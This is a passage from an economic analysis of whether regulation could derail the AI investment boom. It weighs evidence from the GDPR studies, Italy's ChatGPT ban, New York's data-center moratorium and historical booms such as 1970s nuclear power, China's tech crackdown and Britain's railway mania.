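| Jia and colleagues, June 2025 | European deals led by American investors | −20.6% in number, −13.2% in money |
| Jia and colleagues, June 2025 | European deals by European investors | −13.0% in number, −4.5% in money, neither distinguishable from chance |
| Jin and colleagues, current version | deals with American investors and no European partner, in data-heavy industries | −19.2% |

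Some of this fall reflects a change of partners rather than a loss of money. In the June 2025 version, deals that combined American and European investors became about 37 percent more likely, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. The 19.2 percent figure counts only deals without a European partner, so a deal that gained one would add to the measured fall.

The June version of NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) estimates that American investment in European ventures fell by about $1.6 billion a year. Venture investment in the EU averaged 0.2 percent of GDP over the decade, or very roughly $30 billion a year, so the drop was about 5 percent of the total. It also eased over time.

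Americans may have invested the money they withheld from Europe in start-ups at home, which would distort the comparison between European and American deals. If Europe has 100 deals and the United States has 200, and ten deals move from Europe to the United States, European deals fall 10 percent and American deals rise 5 percent. The studies would measure a 14 percent fall in European deals relative to American ones, even though the worldwide total is unchanged. None of these studies estimates how much investment the law eliminated worldwide.

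European venture investment kept growing until 2021, as Martin and von Grafenstein note in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review from February 2026. They interpret the venture studies as evidence that the law slowed growth. Two members of the research team, Jia and Wagman, received support from the Data Catalyst Institute for the 2025 work, so confirmation from other researchers would be useful.

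### Apps, cloud computing and new products

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported a much larger effect. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third disappeared around the time GDPR enforcement began, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 percent. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce app use by 30.6 percent.

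Apps to use as a comparison group were hard to find, because the law covers any developer with European users, wherever the developer is based. A rebuttal from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes the loss of apps to Google's own removals instead. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed many that did not. Its store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, about two months before enforcement of the law began. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth over the quarters after May 2018, much as it had before. Europe also provided less than 18 percent of Google's app revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had eliminated a third of the apps.

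The rebuttal is convincing that the effect was smaller than claimed, but not that there was no effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had quit altogether, but its results are still far below a third of all apps.

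*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) looks at cloud computing, which is closer to the data center business. It compares European and American customers of one global provider. By 2020 the Europeans were storing 26 percent less data and using 15 percent less computing than the Americans, relative to earlier trends. That might suggest a privacy law can sharply reduce demand for data centers.

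Martin and von Grafenstein reject this reading. European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, but American demand grew faster. Investment in AI, which uses a great deal of cloud computing, more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe. The drop was also largest among manufacturers, which probably handle less personal data than software companies do. Demirer and colleagues revised their paper the month this criticism appeared, so some of it may apply only to the earlier version.

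The evidence on new products is mixed. Economists at ZEW, a German research institute, found that up to 2020 the law had not reduced how much companies innovated overall. But sales of products new to the whole market fell by 0.9 percent, while sales of products new only to the company rose by 1.8 percent.

Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects at most but concluded that the law significantly harms innovation. They rely heavily on surveys by Bitkom, a German digital trade association. In every survey since 2020, at least 56 percent of companies said the law had caused innovation projects to fail or kept them from starting. These answers don't show how much the companies would have invested without the law.

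### French firms just below 50 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, and take on other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to study regulation's effect on innovation, measured by patents. An early version of the paper covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2021).

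If the duties discourage growth, companies just below 50 employees should be the most reluctant to innovate, because success would push them over the threshold. Aghion and colleagues found a sharp dip in the share of innovative companies just below that threshold. They also found that most companies patented more when their export markets grew for reasons outside their control, but companies just below the threshold responded much less.

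In an economic model fitted to these patterns, the duties act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation nationwide by 5.7 percent, which lowers yearly growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss comes from larger companies innovating less. This makes the national figure less certain than the dip below the threshold, because all larger French companies are under the same rules and there is no exempt group to compare them with. The model also counts only the costs of the duties and leaves out any benefit to workers.

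Even a tenth of a percentage point of growth matters for share prices. In the earlier example of a company worth 250, a permanent fall in growth from 6 to 5.9 percent would lower its value by 2.4 percent, about as much as a 2.6 percent tax on its cash flow would.

In France, only minor innovation declined. A company that has to cross the size threshold anyway would rather grow well past it, which gives it a reason to attempt a major innovation. In Germany, by contrast, sales of the most novel products fell under the GDPR. The difference is plausible because privacy law makes untested uses of data risky, while the French rules make it expensive to grow slightly past the threshold. Neither result supports a general claim that regulation prevents breakthroughs.

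The California and New York AI laws also have a threshold, at $500 million of revenue. A developer whose revenue is doubling every year is unlikely to stop growing to avoid duties that cost a fraction of 1 percent of revenue. The French result would be more worrying if a law placed heavy duties on models above a fixed amount of training computation. Some developers would then have good reason to train their models to just below the limit.

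### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it on April 28, after adding age checks and letting users object to training on their data. Because investors had no warning, the order is a better test of how regulation affects investment than a law that legislators debate for years.

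Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 companies elsewhere in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. They treated information companies and professional services as highly exposed because ChatGPT can help with many of their workers' tasks. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, shares in exposed Italian companies lost about 9 percent relative to the comparison companies.

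The 9 percent estimate compares Italy with other European countries and does not mean that share prices fell by 9 percent. Exposed companies in Italy did about 4 percentage points worse than less exposed ones, while exposed companies elsewhere in Europe did 4.7 points better over the same weeks. More than half of the estimate therefore comes from a gain that exposed companies made elsewhere but not in Italy. A simpler comparison, between exposed and less exposed Italian shares, gives a gap of about 5.5 percentage points.

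Italian shares as a whole showed no clear reaction to the ChatGPT ban. Younger companies lost 6.8 percent relative to older ones, and small companies lost 7.1 percent relative to large ones. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had been helping newcomers catch up, so the ban protected established companies. If they are right, the ban mostly moved value from small companies to large ones.

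The exposed shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Investors may have expected Italy to restrict AI again, or something unrelated to the ban may have been hurting these companies. The estimates give more weight to companies with a higher market value, so bad news at a few large ones could have had a big effect. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts, who published fewer and less accurate forecasts during the ban. Its abstract leaves out the 9 percent figure.

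Many Italians also found ways around the block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while interest in tools for evading the block rose. The early estimate deserves little weight because they replaced this paper in 2024 with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*.

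These studies concern companies that use AI, not companies that build it. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and Italy was a small part of its market. The studies do suggest that estimates based on AI companies' shares leave out losses to their customers. If a government banned the best models everywhere, those customers could lose value too, and they would have nowhere else to get the service.

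### New York's pause on large data centers

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that blocks new large data centers in New York for up to a year. It was the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale centers, according to News 12's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium bill, but Hochul acted without it (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026).

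The case for the pause is that New York needs time to write rules. State officials are to use the year to set guidelines that protect residents and the environment, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. Hochul also told the state's Department of Public Service to consider a fund that would require data centers to invest in the aging power grid, according to BKReader's *NY Puts 1-Year Pause on Data Centers*. One objection is that builders will go to other states, so New York would lose the investment and the total number of data centers would not fall.

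By early December, the pause had been in place for less than five months, and its effect on individual projects was still unclear. A company that had planned to build in New York could respond in several ways, with very different consequences for the national boom.

| Company's response | Investment in New York | Investment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the pause to end | falls, then recovers | falls by the same amount, then recovers |
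| Builds in another state | falls | stays about the same |
| Builds a center small enough to be exempt | falls somewhat | falls somewhat, unless it builds the rest elsewhere |
| Cancels a project it would have finished | falls | falls |
| Drops a project it would never have built | stays the same | stays the same |

A count of canceled projects would lump together several of these responses. A good study would follow every project that had applied for power in New York before July 14 and check what the same companies built in nearby states afterward. It would also look for data centers clustered just below the size limit, as French companies are just below 50 employees.

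Whether a company should wait or move depends more on what the coming guidelines say than on the one-year delay. In the earlier example, a data center would earn a profit of 50 without restrictions and 25 in a second state with settled rules. If the company were sure that New York would allow profitable building after a year, it would wait, because 50 a year from now is worth 45.5 today. It should move if it thinks the chance of acceptable guidelines is below 55 percent.

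New York could therefore keep more investment by publishing draft guidelines early, even if it didn't shorten the pause. An unspecified grid charge discourages investment because builders can't tell whether a project will still be profitable after they pay it.

A pause in one state is likely to shift more investment to other states than it eliminates nationally, though this would be less true if Texas imposed the moratorium that Hinojosa promised.

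### AI laws are too new for the same test

The EU's AI Act may eventually provide better evidence than its privacy law does, but most of the act's effects are too recent to measure this way. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and the EU has postponed some other duties. Jia, Jin and Wagman used almost a year of data from after enforcement of the privacy law began, so an equivalent study of the new fines would need data up to the middle of 2027.

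German surveys offer an early hint about demand for AI, although the questions were about the GDPR, a data protection law. In Bitkom's surveys, the share of companies that said the law obstructed their use of AI rose from 34 percent in 2022 and 2023 to 52 percent in 2024. ZEW found a smaller rise in Germany's information industries, from 13 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2024. More companies were trying to use AI by then, so more would have run into the law even if it had not become more burdensome.

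A study of funding under the AI Act will also have to account for the American boom. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, more than twice the EU's typical annual venture investment in the period the GDPR studies covered. Researchers who simply compared European and American AI funding would mistake the effect of the boom for damage from European law. They could instead compare AI companies under heavier and lighter duties within Europe, as Jin and colleagues compared industries. But companies that expected heavy duties may have redesigned their products or moved before the law took effect.

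The effects of American state laws are hard to measure for different reasons. Most frontier developers do business in California, so few comparable companies fall outside its law. A study like the French one would also need hundreds of developers with revenue close to $500 million, and there are only a handful.

### From start-ups to hyperscalers

The percentages from these studies do not transfer to AI capital spending. The largest falls in venture funding were at companies less than three years old that depended on outside investors. Hyperscalers, which pay for most of the AI boom, have lawyers, established customers and easy access to the bond market. Even if a rule cut their spending to 26 percent below what it would otherwise have been, the boom might continue. Four of them spent 84 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier, and a 26 percent reduction would have left growth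 of 36 percent.

The results apply better to the weaker companies around them. Neoclouds and AI start-ups need outside money, and their investors may not know how to judge a new law. American venture investors responded to the GDPR by letting European investors lead deals, and lenders might similarly leave AI projects in an unfamiliar state to local banks. That could make borrowing slower or more expensive without stopping it.

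Privacy rules can also favor companies that are already large. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a study which found that, after California passed its privacy law, voice AI makers with large stores of their own data did better and invested more. Smaller rivals had relied on buying data, which the law restricted. Strict AI rules could have a similar effect if only the richest developers could afford the required tests, and the loss of challengers would then not show up in total spending.

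It is also unclear whether the GDPR did more harm through the burden it imposed or through doubt about what it meant. Martin and von Grafenstein themselves disagree about the remedy. Martin would loosen the restrictions on data, while von Grafenstein thinks the law already allows much of what companies want to do and would clarify the law instead. In Bitkom's surveys, about 80 percent of German companies named legal uncertainty as a key problem. If von Grafenstein is right, a strict AI law with precise limits might discourage less investment than a milder but vaguer one.

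A cap on training would differ from all of these rules because companies could not make a larger model legal by meeting extra requirements. The GDPR permits almost any use of data if a company has a valid legal basis and follows the rules, and French companies may hire a fiftieth employee if they accept the added duties. Italy's ban was a prohibition, but it ended after four weeks and people could evade it. The studies are therefore more useful for predicting the effects of audits and testing than the effects of a long halt.

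AI spending is also concentrated in so few companies that averages may be misleading. Venture funding depends on thousands of separate decisions, so unusual choices tend to cancel out. But Amazon alone accounts for about 30 percent of the 2026 spending planned by the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally. If a rule led Amazon to halve its spending and the other three changed nothing, the total would fall by 15 percent.

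## Technology booms hit by government action

Average effects on start-ups and apps are a poor guide to whether a government can end a whole boom. A few past booms are closer comparisons, because investment or share prices collapsed around the time a government stepped in. Each boom also had another problem, such as weak demand or rising interest rates, so the order of events matters as much as the size of the fall.

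### American nuclear power in the 1970s

A nuclear plant, like a data center, is expensive, and a company must pay for it long before knowing what it will earn. American electric utilities had ordered 131 reactors by the end of 1971. They ordered 79 more in the next two years, then almost stopped ordering them. The counts below come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency.

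| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |

Reactor orders fell 90 percent between 1973 and 1975, and utilities had canceled 52 reactors by the end of 1978. The decline therefore began before March 1979, when a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That accident is a popular explanation for the decline, but Koomey disputes it in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*.

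Safety regulation is a more likely cause because it tightened earlier. Regulators had issued 21 guides to acceptable design and construction by 1971 and 143 by 1978, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), by the Washington think tank IFP. A 1980 study that IFP cites attributed a 176 percent rise in the cost of a plant between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to new regulation. Many of the new rules applied to plants that were already half built, so crews had to tear out finished work. The minimum time needed to build a reactor doubled from four years to eight.

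But orders peaked in 1973, after two years of fast-growing regulation. Demand and finance changed next. The Arab oil embargo that autumn raised electricity prices and slowed the economy. Utilities had expected peak demand to grow by about 7 percent a year, which would double it in ten years. By 1982 their regional forecasts ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 percent, and at 3 percent demand takes more than 23 years to double.

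Utilities were also finding it harder to raise money. In 1965 their shares sold for 2.3 times the recorded value of the assets behind them, but by 1975 they sold for only 0.8 times that value. Selling new shares below the recorded value hurts existing shareholders, so managers had a strong reason to build less. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors they had already ordered. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* attributes the deferrals to falling demand and the difficulty of raising capital.

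Utilities gave similar reasons for canceling 100 reactors between 1972 and 1982. They cited weaker demand forecasts for 52, financial limits for 44, regulation for 38 and a lost cost advantage for 18, often giving more than one reason per reactor. They never cited changing regulation as the only reason. That record is fairly persuasive because utilities had an incentive to blame regulators. State commissions decided how much of the loss customers would pay and excluded money that managers had spent imprudently.

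Regulation and finance are hard to separate, though, because delay makes borrowing more expensive. Suppose a plant costs 100 before interest, the utility spends the money evenly during construction, and interest is 10 percent a year. The total cost is about 122 if construction takes four years and about 150 if it takes eight. Regulatory delays kept utilities paying high interest rates for longer, and the higher those rates were, the more each delay cost.

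Coal and gas plants faced the same weak demand, so they offer a rough comparison. Utilities canceled only 39 of them, which together had about a fifth of the capacity of the canceled reactors. Something particular to nuclear power must have mattered. Regulation is an obvious candidate, but reactors also cost 30 to 100 percent more than coal plants and took longer to build, so a shortage of money would have hurt them more even if the rules had not changed.

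Later research on costs does not settle the matter. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes about 30 percent of the increase in containment building costs between 1976 and 2017 to direct interference from safety compliance. IFP wrongly presents this as a share of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. The containment building made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's direct and indirect costs, and orders for plants had collapsed before 1976.

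Regulation therefore probably did not start the collapse, but it helped prevent a recovery by making reactors slower and more expensive to build. For AI, the closest parallel would be a government that kept changing its safety requirements for half-finished data centers just as demand was weakening.

But the losses would fall on different people. When a utility recovered the cost of a canceled reactor over ten years, the usual period, its investors bore less than a third of the loss. Customers paid part of it through their electricity bills, and taxpayers covered the rest because the utility could deduct the loss from its taxable income. A neocloud could also deduct a loss if it had profits to offset, but it can't bill customers for a data center it never finishes.

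### Two shocks near the Nasdaq's peak

The Nasdaq Composite reached its dot-com peak on March 10, 2000. Within four weeks, two government actions coincided with some of the largest falls in the index's history.

On March 14, 2000, the *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* called for scientists everywhere to have free access to raw data on the human genome. Several companies were racing a public project to map the genome and hoped to profit from the results. Two of them fell sharply that day, Celera by 19 percent and Incyte by 27 percent, according to Lewis's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*. The Nasdaq biotechnology index fell 12.5 percent and the whole Nasdaq 4 percent, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Wall Street and the commercial exploitation of the human genome* (2000).

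Investors in genomics stocks were reacting partly to a rule that did not exist. BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) traced the selling to false reports that the US patent office had decided against patents on genes. A news channel had paraphrased the White House press secretary as saying so. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the actual statement, by Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, accepted patents on gene-based inventions, and that the two leaders could not make companies share their data. An industry lobbyist told Seachrist that "the media and the markets have it 100 percent wrong."

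Lewis calls the slide temporary. The statement clearly set it off, but biotechnology shares were already vulnerable because they had risen 81 percent in two months and had been falling since March 6. The episode resembles the brief fall in AI shares in September 2026, which also followed a call with no legal force. The genomics companies fell much further, perhaps because investors thought the patent office had already made its decision.

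The antitrust case against Microsoft had more legal force. The US government had accused the company of illegally protecting its monopoly in personal-computer software. Settlement talks failed on April 1, 2000, a Saturday, and Microsoft's shares fell 14.5 percent that Monday, a loss of about $80 billion in market value, according to Benzinga, a financial news site. The Washington Times (2000) reported that the Nasdaq fell 349 points the same day, or 7.6 percent, its largest point drop until then.

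The judge released the ruling at 5 p.m., after the market had closed, so Monday's fall was a response to the failed talks and the expected verdict. On Tuesday, the Nasdaq dropped more than 570 points before recovering to close 75 points lower, according to Computerworld (2000). Microsoft lost another 3.3 percent. Investors had already priced in most of the bad news, much as they seem to have done with Nvidia on the day after the 2026 election.

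Business Insider's *Microsoft's stock just hit the highest point* suggests that the government's case against Microsoft may have helped to change investors' minds about technology companies in general. Tom Hazlett, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told The Washington Times (2000) that the case had "rattled the markets." The newspaper put the loss to Microsoft's shareholders at at least $150 billion by late April, after rumors that the government would try to break up the company.

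The Microsoft case is a poor explanation for the wider collapse. Before trading opened on April 3, the Nasdaq was already more than 9 percent below its March peak and had fallen in four of the previous five sessions (Ulick, 2000, *Nasdaq sinks 350 points*). Investors had spent a month moving money from technology into older industries, whose shares rose that day. Many other technology companies stood to gain from a weaker Microsoft, and Klein predicted that the ruling would increase competition and innovation (Klein, 2000, *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Joel I. Klein*). If investors had been worried only about Microsoft, its rivals' shares should have held up better.

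In June 2001 an appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft in two, but the Nasdaq kept falling for more than a year. Debt, interest rates and overbuilding were larger causes of the dot-com and telecom collapse than the Microsoft case.

### China's campaign against internet companies

China provides the best evidence that strict rules can deflate a technology sector. In early November 2020 its regulators halted a share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest share sale to date. Regulators soon issued new rules for online lenders, and the competition authorities acted just as quickly, according to AVCJ, a trade publication for private equity investors.

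On February 7, 2021, China's government introduced antitrust guidelines for internet platforms. The guidelines restricted price discrimination, favoritism toward a platform's own products, and acquisitions. In April, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. They told 34 of the largest internet companies to stop monopolistic practices or face similar treatment, according to eMarketer's *China’s tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. Within a year of the guidelines, Tencent had cut its stake in the retailer JD.com from 17 percent to 2.3 percent, and ByteDance had closed its investment department.

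The harshest rule came in July 2021, when the Chinese government barred companies that tutor children in core school subjects from making a profit. Shares in two of the largest, New Oriental and TAL Education, lost more than half their value in a day. Investors had little doubt about the cause, because this tutoring was the companies' main business.

eMarketer estimates that the whole campaign erased $1 trillion from the value of Chinese shares in 2021. The fines explain very little of this. Alibaba's came to 4 percent of its yearly sales, and a single payment of that size would lower the value of the earlier example company by only 0.6 percent. Investors must have been afraid of slower growth and of whatever the government might do next.

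*Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) examines the effect on start-ups. It compares 41 industries where six large platforms, including Alibaba and Tencent, had a strong presence with 127 industries where they did not. The study covers the year before and the year after the guidelines, and it excludes the platforms' own investments.

Venture investments in the affected industries fell by about 23 percent relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell by about 17 percent. The reported figures, 26.7 and 18.7 percent, are differences in logarithms. The drop in investment began immediately, while the drop in new companies built up over several months. Leaving out education barely changed the results, so the tutoring ban does not explain them. The later journal version, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, also finds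 less investment and fewer start-ups.

Much of the relative fall came from growth elsewhere, as in the studies of Europe's privacy law. The average affected industry went from 3.43 investments a month to 3.08, a decline small enough to be chance, while the average for other industries rose from 3.84 to 5.18. The monthly total across all 168 industries increased by about a quarter, so investors seem to have moved their money rather than withdrawn it.

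National figures for 2021 are consistent with this. Investors stopped making investments for a few weeks in the summer, but venture funding still reached a record $131 billion for the year, according to Caixin's *China Venture Funding Hits Record $131 Billion Despite Crackdown* (2022). The South China Morning Post's *China venture funding hits record US$131 billion despite crackdown* reported that entrepreneurs and investors turned from consumer internet businesses to computer chips, robotics and business software.

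Private investors may have pulled back without it showing in the totals, because state investment was growing too. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) finds that since 2014 government venture funds have gradually come to grow faster than private ones, and that they favor manufacturing. To offset a fall in private AI investment, the American government would have to find similar sums of public money.

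Funding did fall sharply the following year. GlobalData's *Venture capital investment in China startups nosedives 46.4% in 2022* (2023) reports a drop from $107 billion to $57.4 billion. (GlobalData counts fewer 2021 investments than Caixin does.) The number of deals fell by only 14 percent, so most of the decline came from deals getting smaller. GlobalData blames both the crackdown and China's strict COVID controls, which closed whole cities in 2022. Interest rates were also rising in much of the world. Nobody has shown how much of the 2022 fall the crackdown caused.

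### Why speed and breadth mattered

The campaign was sudden, so its effects are easier to see than those of most regulation. Investors in the tutoring companies took most of the loss at once instead of over years of debate. The companies also had no time to develop other products before the rule destroyed their main one.

A sudden ban can also frighten investors in companies it does not cover. Suppose the tutoring ban convinces investors that there is a 2 percent chance each year that the government will wipe out the company in the earlier example, which is worth 250. That has about the same effect as raising the discount rate from 10 to 12 percent, so the company's value falls by a third, to 167, even though it faces no new rule.

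The campaign's breadth did further damage because the large platforms also invested in start-ups and were potential buyers of them. When regulators restricted the platforms' acquisitions, start-ups lost a source of money and their other investors lost a way to cash out. Nvidia and the hyperscalers also finance some of their own customers, so a rule that stopped hyperscalers from investing could hurt developers even if it did not apply to them.

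But the campaign was broad only within the consumer internet. A Leiden University lecturer writing for DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, objects to the term "tech crackdown" because the campaign barely touched chips, robotics, business software and biotechnology. Venture investors could leave the internet sector and still invest in Chinese technology. They would have fewer alternatives if a government restricted AI models, data centers and chips together.

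As the campaign was ending, the lecturer noted that official documents still described large technology companies as important to China's development. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about $1 billion and signaled that most of the problems they had found were fixed. Alibaba's shares were still worth less than half of their 2020 peak. A weak Chinese economy had also hurt the shares, but easing the rules did not restore the old price. Even under a friendlier policy, investors still knew that the government was willing to take such measures.

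American AI legislation has mostly moved more slowly. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law gave companies months to prepare. Governors' orders are closer to the Chinese actions in speed, but a one-year pause on new buildings in one state threatens much less of a company's value than a ban on profit.

### Japan's limit on property lending

Japan's boom of the late 1980s was in shares and land rather than a new technology, but its government acted directly on credit, which no AI safety rule would do. In March 1990 the finance ministry asked banks to keep their property lending growing more slowly than their total lending. A bank whose property loans were growing 20 percent a year while its total loans grew 10 percent would have had to cut new property lending by at least half.

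The request had no legal force, but *Monetary and Financial Policy*, from Japan's Ministry of Finance, credits it with helping to stop the bubble's growth, together with higher interest rates. The ministry had been issuing milder guidance since 1985 and questioning banks about particular loans since 1987, without visible effect.

The lending limit cannot have started the fall in share prices, because it came in March 1990 and prices began falling in January. The Nikkei average had tripled in four years to its peak of 38,915 on December 29, 1989. Japan's central bank had already raised its main lending rate from 2.5 percent to 4.25 percent by the end of 1989, and it raised the rate again to 5.25 percent in March 1990 and 6 percent in August.

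The lending limit was more likely to have affected land prices, which kept rising for a while after share prices began to fall. An index of land prices in the largest cities fell 15 percent in 1992 and nearly 25 percent in 1993, and eventually lost 87 percent of its peak value, according to *Heisei Blues*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com. Borrowers had used land as security for their loans, so each fall in its price reduced what they could borrow to buy more. *Dealing with a banking crisis*, which Nelson and Tanaka wrote for the Bank of England, names both the lending limit and the higher interest rates in describing how the booms ended. Because the two coincided, no one can say precisely how much each contributed.

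*Lessons of the 1997 Financial Crisis in Japan* describes how banks also lent to property buyers indirectly, through specialized housing-loan companies with looser standards. A limit on one kind of lender is easier to avoid when borrowers can turn to others. A limit on bank loans to neoclouds would have the same weakness, because private lenders and bond investors already provide much of the money for data centers.

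Among current American proposals, Ramzanali's plan to restrict circular investment and hidden debt most resembles Japan's policy. If it worked, it would affect borrowers' funding directly, whereas a safety test does so only if it delays or reduces their revenue.

### The bias in choosing crashes

All of these cases are famous because something collapsed, and choosing them for that reason makes government action look more dangerous than it is. Suppose governments imposed strict rules on ten of 20 technology booms, and five booms in each group crashed. The rules made no difference, but a historian who studied only the five regulated booms that crashed would find a crash after regulation every time.

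Booms have sometimes continued despite government action. In November 1999, the judge in the Microsoft case found that the company held monopoly power, an important step toward the ruling the following April. The Nasdaq gained more than 50 percent in the four months after the November finding. Japan's land boom continued through several years of official guidance, and AI shares reached records in October 2026 after the governor of Texas had ordered a halt to data center permits.

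Nuclear power kept growing outside the United States, although it is one of the most heavily regulated technologies. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that China's nuclear output rose by almost 800 percent in two decades while American output stayed level. That growth required heavy investment in new reactors. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, though independently checked figures for their costs are mostly missing.

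China's government owns the main nuclear companies and can direct bank lending to them, so its experience does not show that private investors would have kept investing. Pielke also argues that the rise in American costs resulted from policy choices and was avoidable. If so, how a country regulates matters more than how heavily it does. A fair test would require listing technology booms without regard to how they ended, then comparing those that met strict rules with those that did not.

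The confidence ratings below are judgments based on the timing of each fall and the strength of its other possible causes.

| Case | What fell | Did the fall last? | Confidence that government action was a major cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power, 1970s | reactor orders, from 41 in 1973 to 4 in 1975 | yes, for decades | low for the first collapse; medium for the lack of recovery |
| Clinton–Blair statement, March 2000 | biotechnology shares, 12.5% in a day | briefly | high for that day; low for later losses |
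| Microsoft ruling, April 2000 | Microsoft, 14.5% in a day; Nasdaq, 7.6% | yes, amid a wider collapse | high for Microsoft that day; low for the dot-com collapse |
| China's platform rules, 2020–2022 | platform shares; venture deals in affected industries, by about 23% relative to others | shares, yes; total venture funding hit a record in 2021, then fell | high for shares; medium for the affected deals; low for the 2022 fall in total funding |
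| China's tutoring ban, July 2021 | tutoring shares, by more than half in a day | yes | very high |
| Japan's lending limit, March 1990 | land prices, eventually by 87% in the largest cities | yes, for over a decade | medium, jointly with interest rates; low for share prices |

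## Technology booms that ended on debt, interest rates and overbuilding

Two of the largest technology booms in history, in British railways in the 1840s and in the internet and telecommunications in the 1990s, collapsed without any strict new rules. The usual explanation is that companies and their investors had committed to building far more than customers would pay for, and had to keep paying for it after credit became scarcer. Governments contributed mainly by helping the booms grow.

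### Britain's railway boom

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843, 805 in 1844 and 2,700 in 1845, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway when the boom began.

Railway companies sold their shares in instalments. An investor usually paid 10 percent at first and promised the rest, which the company would demand in a series of "calls" as construction went on. On a £20 share, the first payment was £2. If investors then expected the finished line to be worth 10 percent more than it cost, the share was worth £4, double the first payment, because its owner would get £22 of railway for another £18. If they expected the line to be worth 10 percent less than it cost, the share was worth nothing, and the owner still owed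 £18.

Campbell (2011) measured this effect in *Bubbles and Leverage* using daily prices for 442 railway companies. In 1845, people who bought shares in a new railway's initial offering gained an average of 107 percent on the first day of trading. They would have gained only 3 to 7 percent if they had paid in full at the start. By the end of that year, investors had paid £15.6 million toward 186 new railways, enough to build 18 or 19 of them, and still owed £142 million.

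Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845 and stayed near the peak until October. The Bank of England raised its lending rate on October 16, according to the New York Fed. Odlyzko thinks it did so largely to restrain railway speculation. News of potato blight arrived at about the same time. Shares in the Great Western, Britain's largest railway, fell 40 percent from their August peak, according to the investment firm Winton (2018).

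Parliament's timetable probably added to the strain. Promoters seeking approval in 1846 had to submit their plans by November 30, 1845. They also needed a contract in which shareholders who had paid their first 10 percent promised to provide three-quarters of the capital. Many companies were therefore collecting first payments while credit was tightening. But the deadline cannot explain the fall by itself, because share prices kept rising when the same deadline applied in November 1844.

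By the end of November 1845, railway shares had lost 18 percent, little more than a quarter of their eventual loss. The rest took more than four years. The calls help explain why the decline lasted so long. Campbell examined 971 of them and found that a company's shares did 9.7 percent worse than other railway shares in the week of a call, probably because people sold some shares to pay what they owed on others. Over five weeks the gap shrank to 4.7 percent, so about half the loss was temporary. But new calls kept coming, especially between 1846 and 1848.

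The two main accounts of the boom give nearly the same size for the fall but differ on its dates and on the number of new schemes. The table compares Odlyzko's figures with those in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012).

| | Campbell and Turner | Odlyzko |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the index | all railways | a few established railways |
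| Peak | August 8, 1845 | July 1845 |
| Low | April 19, 1850 | October 1849 |
| Fall from peak to low | 66% | 64% |
| Schemes submitted for the 1846 session | 562 | about 800 |

The last row may differ because some promoters filed plans and never completed an application. The different mix of companies probably explains the dates.

### Building continued after shares fell

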